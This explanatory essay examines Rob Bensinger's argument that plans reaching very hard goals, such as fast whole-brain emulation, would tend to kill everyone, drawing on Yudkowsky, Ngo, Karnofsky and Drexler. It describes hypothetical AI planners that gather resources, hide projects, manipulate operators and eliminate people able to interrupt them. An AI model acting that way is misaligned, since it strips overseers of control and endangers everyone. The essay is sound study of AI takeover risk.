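# Why plans that reach very hard goals may be dangerous in themselves: an argument for expecting catastrophe from AGI

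## The argument and its premises

Some researchers expect that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do the whole range of thinking that people do, would kill everybody. Rob Bensinger, who was on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a list of ten points in April 2023 called *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. In the second point, he argues that the danger lies in plans. If a sequence of actions is powerful enough to achieve something extremely hard, then carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even without malice or self-awareness. He thinks a popular version of the worry, in which the machine wakes up or becomes an "agent" with wants of its own and then turns on its makers, puts the danger in the wrong place.

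### The terms

A *plan* is a sequence of possible actions, and its *target state* is the state of the world it is meant to bring about. Bensinger counts thoughts and text outputs as actions, so a plan doesn't require robotics. It can include a page of instructions for a laboratory technician as well as the technician's work. Plans can also branch, with instructions such as "if the first batch fails, do this". The *planner* is whatever produces or selects the plan, which may be a person, a search program or a trained AI system. The claim concerns only hard-to-reach target states, those that very few of the possible plans would bring about, so it doesn't cover easy goals such as making a cup of tea.

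*STEM-level AGI* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is Bensinger's own term. He wanted a clear threshold, because on some definitions GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, might already have counted as AGI. He means an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as skilled humans. Such a system could still be bad at physics if it had never studied it, just as a clever person could. In a May 2023 follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he concedes that the term has no formal definition and offers a more testable one, which is AI that matches smart humans across all the scientific work of a single hard science. He expects any AI that can do this to manage the other sciences as well, because the human brain can do both astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected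 it for either.

*Whole-brain emulation* is a working computer copy of a human brain. *Everything and More*, a paper on the technique's prospects, describes the basic goal as a software model of a person's mind that could be stored and later loaded onto new hardware. Bensinger's example of a superhumanly ambitious technological goal is a fast emulation, which would think more quickly than the brain it copies. He would be glad to have one, and writes in the follow-up that if careful AGI developers could run at a thousand times the speed of careless ones, watching the world for dangerous projects would probably be fairly easy. The goal doesn't involve killing anyone, so something else must make the plans deadly.

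### The thought experiment

Suppose a plan is drawn at random from all the plans in some formal language, such as a programming language, that would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation. Shorter plans get more weight, since an infinite list can't be sampled with equal odds. Someone who knows only that the plan would work can press a button to execute it. Bensinger claims that pressing the button would, with very high probability, kill all humans.

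That probability is the combined weight of the successful plans that kill everyone, divided by the combined weight of all successful plans. Bensinger expects it to be close to one. This depends on counting only successful plans, because nearly everything one could write in a formal language is gibberish, and a plan drawn at random from all of it would almost certainly do nothing. Nobody could actually draw from only the successful plans, since knowing which plans would work is most of the difficulty of the original problem. The exercise is meant to separate the danger of a plan from the motives of a planner. Bensinger expects the plan to be lethal even though it has no wants and no human-hating mind assembled the set it came from. "The danger is in the cognitive work," he writes. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* has a similar exercise with plans for curing cancer.

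### Four premises

Bensinger gives three reasons for expecting the button to kill everyone, and then a separate reason for thinking that the exercise bears on real AI. As numbered premises they come to this:

1. Reaching a very hard target state takes knowledge and capabilities that suffice for many dangerous things.
2. Most of the plans that succeed gather resources and remove threats.
3. At that scale, these steps kill people.
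4. AI training yields something more like a random successful plan than like a plan made by brilliant humans.

Premise 1 is about means. A project that quickly achieved whole-brain emulation would presumably have mastered very fine-grained brain scanning, a good deal of biology and powerful computing, and it could use those abilities for many other things. But having the means to cause harm isn't enough to cause it. For example, a hospital laboratory may be able to culture a pathogen without ever releasing it.

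Premise 2 gives a reason to use those means. More computers, money and energy, and fewer parties able to interfere, improve the odds of almost any large project, so plans for unrelated ends include the same steps (the general thesis is called instrumental convergence). Bensinger's own claim is slightly weaker. He writes that a plan is *likelier to succeed* if it includes such steps, which doesn't by itself show that most successful plans include them. A reader pointed this out early, in the LessWrong comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, arguing that a plan that takes over the world might well be more complicated than one that doesn't, and that the weighting counts against complicated plans.

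Companies also gather resources every day without killing everyone, so the argument needs premise 3. Bensinger describes two ways that acquiring resources and removing threats could lead to human deaths. First, human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight that keep them alive, are matter and energy that could be put to other uses. Second, people are potential threats to a plan because they could build a rival superintelligent AI that carries out a different one. Either would be enough for his argument. Both depend on the plan being so large that it is no longer limited by the ordinary ways of getting supplies and dealing with opponents.

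Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that the great majority of plans reaching a very hard target state are deadly. Someone could accept this without worrying about AI, since nobody chooses plans at random, so the argument needs premise 4, the third of the ten points on Bensinger's list, to apply the claim to real AI systems. Bensinger contrasts a random plan with the plans that "a civilization of human von Neumanns" would produce, meaning people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. He argues that AI developers are building powerful general search processes, which have little in common with a friendly human made of silicon. He doesn't think that training on human writing changes this. A program can model clouds well without being a cloud, and he thinks a program that imitates people well enough to do superhuman science would most likely be an alien sort of optimiser that happens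 to be good at imitation.

Past experience seems to be evidence against Bensinger's view here. One LessWrong commenter observed that people have carried out a great many plans and none has killed everyone so far, and added that the makers of the first atomic bomb checked beforehand that it would not set the atmosphere alight. Bensinger answers in the list itself that nearly all the impressive plans anyone has met came from humans, who overlap hugely in their values, thinking styles and capabilities. If he is right, the good record is evidence about human planners and says very little about plans in general. But the commenter also had checks and reviews in mind, which a mixed team of people and AI systems could keep, and Bensinger's reply about shared values does not address them.

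The thought experiment assumes that the plan achieves what people asked for, which is more optimistic than what Bensinger expects in reality. He treats it as a separate problem that present training methods find systems that act as though they were pursuing the task but may not be pursuing it internally.

### What Bensinger concedes

He claims that the vast majority of plans that reach a hard target are deadly, but not all of them, so some safe plans for fast whole-brain emulation exist. To find them, somebody would have to build machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans, which are strong enough for at least one task that saves the world and far less dangerous than the rest. He thinks such machinery is possible but too difficult to build in the time available with anything like present understanding.

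A second concession, in a footnote, affects premise 4. Bensinger writes that neither the random plan nor the human planner is a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system. He uses the contrast only to argue that people feel relaxed about plans because the plans they meet are weak or were produced by human brains, while AI systems lack the traits that human brains share and will not stay weak forever. Premise 4 is then a comparison between two poor models, and it is unclear how much of the "very high probability" carries over from the button to a trained system. The comparison gives no number, and a planner could be closer to the random draw than to von Neumann and still produce safe plans fairly often. Bensinger also writes that it isn't obvious to him that GPT-like systems can scale to something like whole-brain emulation.

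### The rest of the list

If safe plans exist, catastrophe also requires that people fail to get one, and most of the other nine points are reasons to expect that failure. Two of them concern the planner's arrival. Bensinger expects STEM-level AGI to outperform human scientists immediately or very soon after its invention, and in 2023 he thought the invention could well be five or fifteen years away. Another supports premise 4 by saying that human planners are distinguished by a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, which raising an AI like a child would not reproduce. Four concern the difficulty of steering an AI. Researchers do not know how to align an AI with what people want. Complex new software tends to go wrong in ways its makers did not foresee. Training relies on rough stand-ins for what people want, in systems whose inner workings are opaque. Researchers also lack tools they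 would badly need, such as a way to verify that an AI developing nanotechnology is thinking only about one particular room. The last of the nine is that, as of April 2023, neither the field nor the wider world was taking any of this seriously.

A reader could reject the thought experiment and still find the points about software and opacity worrying. Bensinger himself says that not all of his claims have to be true for the risk to be high. He wrote the list because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, wanted an alternative to posts like "AGI Ruin", a longer piece by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the list's first footnote, Bensinger says that he is summarizing his own main reasons, not trying to make the case others would find most compelling, and that he does not expect a quick overview to make anyone as confident as he is. It would therefore be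 unfair to fault the list for not being a proof.

Stefan Schubert objected on Twitter that nine of the ten reasons are about AI systems and only one is about how society responds. He thought this made the list a better case for taking the risk seriously than for predicting ruin. Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, answered that he needs only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one would. He also granted that uncertainty about society's response is one of the biggest reasons he still has any hope.

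### The version for philosophers

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical statement of the argument with premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger replied in the follow-up of May 2023. Bensinger warned that the real case is not "a crisp deductive argument", since many separate observations each raise his probability, but he gave a deductive version with three premises. The first is that, as a strong default and without breakthroughs in alignment, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can. The second is that STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake. The third is that, unless alignment or global coordination improves dramatically, developers will scale early systems up until those systems can kill all humans. If these premises hold and no such breakthrough is likely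 to come in time, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. Bensinger thinks that no such breakthrough is likely. By "early" he means within five years of some developer correctly recognising that it can build such a system within a year.

This version begins with what AGIs will *want*, language that Bensinger had kept out of the April list. He uses it here because he had a different audience in mind. He counts a system as having goals if it steers toward outcomes at all, even if it has no model of itself, no stable purpose and nothing like human volition. He also restates his earlier claim that the action sequences themselves tend to be dangerous.

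Each version requires him to show something different. If the argument includes goals, he has to establish that AI systems will steer toward outcomes, and that killing people, when it is easy, would help bring about most of the outcomes they might steer toward. If it refers only to plans, he doesn't have to say what an AI wants, but he needs premise 4 to connect the set of plans with the plans that an actual system will produce. Alex Turner (2026), who wrote his doctorate on where instrumental convergence comes from, attacks the argument here in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses the term "success-conditioned convergence" for the claim that a plan is probably dangerous, given that it achieves a hard goal. He objects that drawing plans by length already assumes something about how an AI chooses them. If Turner is right, premises 1 to 3 cannot be settled before premise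 4, because "most plans" has no definite meaning until somebody says how the planner picks.

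## What makes a state of the world hard to reach

Bensinger's claim covers only target states that are hard to reach. Proving an old conjecture, building a railway across a continent and winning a war are all hard, but they require very different things. Premise 1, that reaching a very hard target takes knowledge and capabilities that suffice for many dangerous things, looks much more plausible for some kinds of difficulty than for others.

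### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested a way to put a number on how far a process has steered the world. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worse to better, and some measure of how big a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, counting will do. Take the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

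$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Suppose a safe has twenty switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings opens it. Opening the safe counts for 20 bits, because each bit halves the share of settings that work. If 1,024 of the settings opened it, success would count for 10 bits.

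The number of bits depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", opening the same safe counts as 1 bit. The number also depends on the baseline, meaning the outcomes one would expect if nobody acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, includes this baseline in its general setup as a default distribution. Suppose a careless owner leaves each switch with a 90% chance of already being in the correct position. The safe then has about a 12% chance of being open anyway, and opening it counts as only about 3 bits. A wiki summary of Yudkowsky's post, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), includes the baseline in the definition by measuring power as how improbable the goal would be without the optimization process.

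Bensinger counts plans, and a count of plans can differ from a count of outcomes. Suppose the safe had a button that put all twenty switches in the right position. The correct setting would still be one among 1,048,576, but if half of the possible plans included pressing the button, at least half would succeed. The safe would then be easy to open in the sense that matters for his argument. Technology works in a similar way, so how hard a goal is always depends on the starting point. A world with cheap, very fine brain scanners would be much closer to whole-brain emulation than the present one, and a plan that started there would require fewer new capabilities.

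A count of bits also leaves out how much the outcome matters. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. (If the ranking is only a proxy for what people want, the extra bits may even make things worse.)

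Optimisation power also doesn't measure effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a program now plays provably correct checkers, so by one reading the game no longer takes any optimisation power, though people still find it difficult. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 reprint, asked whether the unit should be bits per second, but noted that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent if someone speeds it up a billionfold. A high score therefore shows that a result was rare, but not that it took great resources or that the steps toward it endangered anyone.

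### Flint's definition

Yudkowsky's measure scores a single result, so someone who happens to open the safe by flipping switches blindly gets the same 20 bits as a locksmith. Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) rules out such luck. It defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the universe moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. The system must do this from any starting point in a broad surrounding region, which Flint calls the basin, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if it is pushed partway up the side.

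A list of instructions that works only if nothing goes wrong can score many bits and still fail Flint's test. A large technological project probably has to pass it, because deliveries arrive late, machines break and people change their minds. People are among the disturbances, which is one reason to expect plans for such projects to deal with people somehow. But a plan can cope with a disturbance without removing its source. When someone opens a window, a heater with a thermostat keeps the room warm by running longer.

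### Three kinds of difficulty

Some goals are hard because the right plan is hard to *find*. Suppose a proof is 2,000 characters long and written in an alphabet of 64 symbols. If exactly one text of that length worked, finding it would take 12,000 bits. Real proofs can be reworded in many ways, so the true figure is lower, but still far higher than for the safe. Once somebody has the proof, they can write it down in an afternoon. Such goals give little support to Premise 1, because the plan itself is just to write symbols on a page, which can be done without acquiring any means of doing harm. The planner must still be very capable, however, and its skill may well carry over to dangerous subjects.

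Other goals are hard to *carry out*. Engineers know how to build a railway, but it takes a lot of steel and labour, and many things all have to go right. If a project has 1,000 steps and each works 99% of the time, the chance that all of them work is about one in 23,000. If each failed step gets one independent second attempt, the chance rises to about 90%. Spare resources are therefore very useful to a large project. But only about ten steps fail on a typical run in this example, so a modest reserve provides nearly all the benefit, and the arithmetic gives no reason to collect everything within reach. Earth-moving, explosives and heavy transport can certainly hurt people, but these capabilities are already common. For this kind of difficulty, premise 1 is true in a rather weak form.

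Goals can also be hard to reach because others *resist*. Winning a war requires the means to defeat an opponent, and those means are dangerous almost by definition. But resistance alone doesn't make a goal dangerous. A chess player's opponent also does everything possible to stop her, yet what she needs to win is of little use outside chess. Premise 1 is strongest when the resistance is physical and no rules limit how either side may respond.

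A plan for fast whole-brain emulation is clearly hard to find and to carry out. Whether it also meets resistance depends partly on what the plan involves. A project that worked openly and asked permission might face little opposition, while one that tried to take over the world's chip factories would face a great deal and need the means to overcome it.

### A test case from mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI supplied an unusually good test of goals whose only difficulty is finding the solution. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough, sorted into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts contain claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems, some decades old. OpenAI estimated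 that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of its commercial products. For a smaller batch of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that generating the text needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's ordinary prices.

If the proofs are right, the model reached some very rare targets by producing text, on a modest budget and without having to overcome an opponent. That condition matters because a plausible but wrong proof is easy to produce. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of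 Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. But he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious, and worries about the majority that have no Lean version.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised fourteen others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior academic looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

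For the question about difficulty, though, most of the manuscripts could be wrong and the example would still work. It needs only some results that are both correct and very hard to find, and the Lean versions make it likely that there are some. (Lean confirms that a proof follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement proved is the one they cared about.)

Searching also uses resources. A blind search for a 20-bit target takes about a million tries on average, and every further bit doubles the number. Sensible planners don't search for proofs blindly, but more computing power helps with almost any search. A month before the big release, OpenAI had claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint, the company said the solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise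 and verify. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some US$15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations. If they were true, even a purely intellectual goal would have involved heavy spending and a conflict over other people's work. The running costs also exclude the cost of building the model. Like the button on the safe, the model makes the goal easier to reach only for someone who already has it.

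Bensinger's general wording, about plans that push the world toward "some sufficiently-hard-to-reach state", is therefore too broad if "hard" just means that few plans succeed. He could reply that the manuscripts came from one actual system that people had set to work on mathematics, not from a random draw over every plan that would end in a proof, and that some of those other plans would begin by seizing a great many computers. So the release shows that harmless plans for such goals exist and that a real planner can produce them. It doesn't settle what most of the plans are like, or how AI agents behave when they have tools and a hard task outside mathematics. But it does mean that a defence of premise 1 can't rely only on successful plans being hard to find, and has to rest on goals that involve changing the physical world.

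### Why hard technology may need broad capabilities

Bensinger's case is stronger for such goals. Many of the capabilities these goals require are *dual use*, meaning they can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. For instance, a method for designing proteins might yield medicines or toxins.

The rest of his list can be used to argue that the capabilities would be broad. Bensinger notes that the physical world, unlike a Go board, is too complex to simulate in full. A planner has to model it at many levels of detail and keep choosing which level and which parts are worth thinking about. Because the problems are so varied, the rules of thumb that guide those choices have to be general, whereas a Go program can rely on ones that are useful only in Go. He also thinks that the sciences are more useful together than apart, since one insight can make possible dozens of others that depend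 on it.

He grants that a narrow system might in principle master just one hard science, but he expects developers to build general reasoners first. If he is right, a planner that could invent fast emulation would also be able to do a good deal of dangerous chemistry and biology, even if nobody had asked for that ability.

This seems plausible to me as a claim about planners, but it is weaker as a claim about plans. 

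The capabilities needed for a large technological project can be divided among many parties, as they are for most advanced technology today. One firm may make the scanners and another the chips, while university laboratories do the biology. Anyone who wanted to misuse the project's dangerous capabilities would first have to bring them together. Bensinger also doesn't say which dangerous things the capabilities would suffice for. A machine that scans brain tissue very finely would make a poor weapon, but a general ability to build molecular machinery might make a terrible one. Premise 1 is therefore more convincing for routes to emulation that involve something like molecular machinery than for routes that rely on better microscopes and bigger computers.

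### When thinking cannot replace experiments

Readers of Bensinger's list objected that technology needs more than cleverness. One commenter wrote that "a centrifuge is a centrifuge is a centrifuge" and argued that no amount of intelligence can speed up a machine that takes at least an hour to run. Another listed constraints on a human-level AI trying to improve itself, including capital, energy, materials, cooling, robotic manipulation, private knowledge and regulation, and thought it nearly impossible to get around all of them within hours or days.

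The objection is older than Bensinger's post. The writer Kevin Kelly holds that intelligence is only one factor in progress, according to The New Atlantis. A commenter on *Think Twice*, a LessWrong reply to Kelly, offered the Large Hadron Collider as the best example, because particle accelerators have had nothing like Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. The same commenter still expected superintelligence to be a big deal, with the slowest parts of civilisation holding back the rest.

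This is a strong argument about speed, but it weakens Bensinger's case less than it might seem to. He explains in the comments that he isn't ruling out a year of work with STEM-level AGI before it becomes dangerous. His claim is closer to "we won't have decades", which allows for delays of some months.

Physical bottlenecks make it less likely that anyone will have a working plan soon, but they also make the working plans bigger, which is awkward for anyone who finds the objection reassuring. The thought experiment considers only plans that succeed. If thought could replace experiments, such a plan might need little more than a computer and a few orders to suppliers, but otherwise it must include the experiments and the buildings, machines, materials and energy to perform them.

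The size of the increase depends on whether the experiments can run in parallel. If a project needs 10,000 one-hour centrifuge runs, one machine working around the clock would take nearly fourteen months. If the runs are independent, a hundred machines could finish in a little over four days, so a planner in a hurry has a reason to get more laboratories. It could rent them, but it would then have to satisfy their owners, who can ask what the work is for.

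If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra machines don't help. The planner can try to design the experiments so that it needs fewer, but otherwise it has to wait. A long wait gives people more time to notice a dangerous project and stop it. It also gives the planner more reason to hide the project or gain control over anyone who might interrupt it.

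## Whether a plan can be dangerous without an agent

Bensinger thinks a planner doesn't need a mind to hide its project and gain control over anyone who might interrupt it, even though this behavior makes it sound like a villain. Yudkowsky spent years trying to convey the same idea through stories about machines that have no thoughts and still do terrible things. But each story still includes a rule for choosing among possible futures, and much of the danger depends on that rule.

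### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner asks for heads and flips a coin, time resets whenever the coin lands tails, so the owner only ever sees heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too improbable, it suffers a mechanical failure before that outcome occurs.

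The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails only 1%, the odds for a fair coin go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, suppose an outcome $x$ would ordinarily happen with probability $p(x)$ and brings a reset with probability $r(x)$. The chance that the owner ends up seeing it is then

$$P(x)=\frac{p(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(1-r(y))}$$

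where the sum covers every possible outcome $y$. The pump starts from what might have happened anyway and makes some of it likelier.

In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and can't go into a burning building to save their mother. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam drops out of the sky and crushes the owner before they can reach it.

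The beam is directly relevant to premise 2, that successful plans tend to remove threats. If pressing the button nearly always causes a reset, the remaining histories are mostly ones in which the owner is satisfied or can't press it. Filtering outcomes was enough to remove the one person who could interfere, even though nobody instructed the pump to attack anyone and it has no concept of an owner.

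The pump would not necessarily blow up the building. Suppose the mother has a one-in-five chance of an ordinary rescue and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the owner asks only that she be outside, about one success in 200,000 involves an explosion. Even if the pump reset 99% of the rescues and none of the explosions, a rescue would still be 2,000 times likelier. Some LessWrong readers have objected to the story because ordinary rescues are so much more likely. With these numbers, an explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the pump's settings favour it by more than 200,000 to one. The settings could be that extreme, since Yudkowsky describes reset probabilities as high as 99.999999%. The same device can therefore be mild or lethal, depending on how strongly it is set against ordinary outcomes. When the target state is hard to reach, ordinary events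 rarely or never produce it, so strange events can account for more of the successes.

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky stresses that the story isn't about an AI. He wrote it to show how much information it takes to specify what people value. If the owner forbids explosions, for instance, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Bensinger's button has the same problem. Its plan would produce a genuine emulation, but a request for an emulation leaves out everything else people care about, including their own survival. The pump shows that an incomplete request can lead to a death without any malice. How often this would happen depends on how many of the likely routes to the goal harm something the request left out.

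### The paperclip time machine

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in September 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). He suggested thinking of a paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible) as a broken time machine. The device emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. It doesn't weigh options, picture the future or decide to hurt anybody. If sending a certain string of DNA to a laboratory would lead to tiny machines that kill the programmers and then make more paperclips than any alternative, the device outputs that string.

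Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all", however it works. He regards it as a fact about the world that killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, so any method that is good enough at finding routes to paperclips will find that one. He learned to think this way from writing an unpublished time travel story in which history had to be consistent. In the story, that requirement alone caused the deaths of the people who built the time machine, because if they had lived they would not have let the traveller go back.

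Yudkowsky grants that a real AI would be weaker than the time machine. The time machine could pick winning lottery numbers, which a superintelligence couldn't do unless it rigged the lottery. He wanted the comparison to stop people from imagining that a very capable AI would overlook things. If a person can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, he argued, a strong enough AI will find that way or a better one.

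The comparison shows that a system's outputs can be deadly regardless of what happens inside it. But Yudkowsky imagined a time machine without limits, so it can't settle Ngo's question of why a strong search couldn't have blind spots, or rules that override its goal. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns of thought that carry over from one to the next. He expects most ways of searching for a capable system to find those general patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the time machine comparison.

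### Consciousness and self-awareness

A set of instructions has the same effects whether or not its source is conscious. A recipe for a poison works the same in a laboratory whether a chemist wrote it out or a printer reproduced it. So someone can believe that no machine will ever feel anything and still find Bensinger's argument convincing.

Self-awareness can also mean having information about oneself. If an AI's model of the world includes the facts that it runs in a certain building and that the staff can turn it off, it can produce plans that take the staff into account. Yudkowsky worried that training could easily produce such a self-model, especially if it were even slightly useful. Ngo thought this unlikely unless training strongly favored it. Neither position requires the AI to have any experience of being itself, because a plan can use the computer's location like any other fact,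 such as the location of a power station.

### Plans that look before they act

A plan written in advance as a fixed list of steps isn't much like an agent, but such plans rarely succeed at anything hard, because the world reacts. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot controller in which a language model runs in a loop. The model writes a plan in ordinary language, acts through software tools, checks what happened and tries to recover from any failure. According to the paper, the main difficulty is keeping the robot's picture of its surroundings correct when sensors are noisy and things change for reasons its world model leaves out. The paper describes coping with unexpected events, while staying safe and sticking to the plan, as "still rather hard in practice".

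Reacting isn't always enough either. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable even though there is no opponent. *TAPE* (2026) uses the game to show two ways a language-model agent can make such a mistake. It may reason its way to a bad push, or the randomness in how it generates text may produce a move that departs from a good plan. A plan for a large project has to anticipate irreversible steps as well as leave room to adjust.

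Bensinger's definition of a plan permits branches, so in principle somebody could write down every reaction beforehand. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky compared this to a book of regulations, which would need an unmanageable number of rules to cover all the complications of the real world. Suppose that sixty times during a project, one of two things happens and somebody must then choose between two next steps, one of which is right. If the right step depends only on the latest event, 120 rules are enough, but if it depends on everything that has happened so far, the last step alone needs more than a billion billion. A program that works out each step from the situation would be far shorter. Since the thought experiment gives shorter plans more weight, the rulebook has practically no chance of being picked.

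However, the plan behind Bensinger's button only has to succeed in the world as it actually is. A fixed list could do that by luck, if it happened to contain the right step at each of the sixty points. Encoding those sixty choices takes only sixty bits, and a program able to run a scientific project is surely much longer. So lucky lists might be more common than planners among the plans that succeed. Real projects run into far more than sixty surprises, which makes lucky lists rarer relative to planners, but it isn't obvious which would be more common.

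In practice, nobody who chooses a plan knows the future, so a plan worth choosing has to work across a range of possible futures, much as Flint's optimising systems have to reach their target from many starting points. To do that, the plan has to include steps for observing what happens and adjusting to it.

Executing the plan clearly amounts to running an agent in a thin sense. It starts a process that monitors the world, compares it with the target state and picks the next step, and most people would call that process an agent if it had a body. A thermostat does the same on a tiny scale, so this thin sense isn't alarming by itself. The danger depends on how much the process can detect, how far ahead it looks and what it can do. Still, Bensinger's contrast between plans and agents is less sharp than it first appears, because a dependable plan for a goal hard enough to worry about usually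 includes something like an agent.

In the comments on Bensinger's list, Ngo objected that the core worry is systems trying to achieve goals. Bensinger replied that convergence is a property of problems, which fits his claim in the list that the thesis of instrumental convergence "holds for the plans themselves".

Both could be right. A hospital that is short of kidneys could get more by killing visitors for theirs. Any surgeon could work that out, but surgeons don't do it. The problem determines which steps would help, but whether those steps are taken depends on the solver.

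Yudkowsky doesn't claim that there is no agent. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drafted a newsletter summary saying that a plan could be dangerous "even if there was no 'agent'" that specifically wanted the plan's goal. In their published discussion from November 2021, Yudkowsky replied that he would never put it that way and that the notion seemed confused to him. He would rather tell people who got stuck on the word "agent" to stop using it.

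### Plans that stay on paper

If a plan does harm only when somebody carries it out, an obvious precaution is to build an AI that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. One of his examples was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would also drive the route itself. He thought that even a very powerful AI could work as a tool by calculating which action would do best on some measure, then explaining the result and the alternatives to a person.

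In the 2021 debate, Ngo raised the similar possibility of a planner that writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select those plans. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines (molecular-scale machines), it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

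Ngo then imagined a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be noticeably less dangerous, but said it would still be dangerous. He described it as "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the thing people feared, because anyone could give it a description of the real world without changing anything else inside it. He also offered Ngo an example of a perfectly safe plan, a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. It is both safe and useless because hardly any work went into it. A plan that could really save the world would be hard to come up with, and the planner would have to understand many complicated things to find it.

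Ngo asked whether training could make such a system spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that in a system designing nanomachines, even 1% spent on working out how to kill the operators would be lethal.

Shah was more hopeful, pointing out that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people executing it don't realise where it leads. The precaution therefore raises the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly, and he thought it might raise it far enough for people to use AI to prevent later disasters. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement. He answered that plans strong enough to save the world when people carry them out would be about as dangerous as before, and that an AI producing weaker plans would make no strategic difference.

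Shah's point seems stronger for plans of middling difficulty. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but Yudkowsky describes megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. Many useful plans, such as a programme of drug trials, fall between these extremes, and reviewers can understand at least part of them. Yudkowsky would say that none of these plans is powerful enough to matter. That is a claim about what it takes to save the world, and it has little to do with whether the plans are safe.

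Text can also turn into action with less human help than Karnofsky assumed. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong post of April 2022, describes a hypothetical language model that writes a program that uses machine-learning models to carry out a list of ideas. Once somebody runs the program, it acts in the world without clear limits on where it stops. The post argues that the model needs no ulterior motive or master plan to write such a program. It only has to recognise that current models can write simple programs of this kind, and that doing so might be an effective way to carry out the ideas.

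### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler made a different proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design chips, and some would develop new services. He argued that together they could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent, without any single system that pursued long-term goals of its own.

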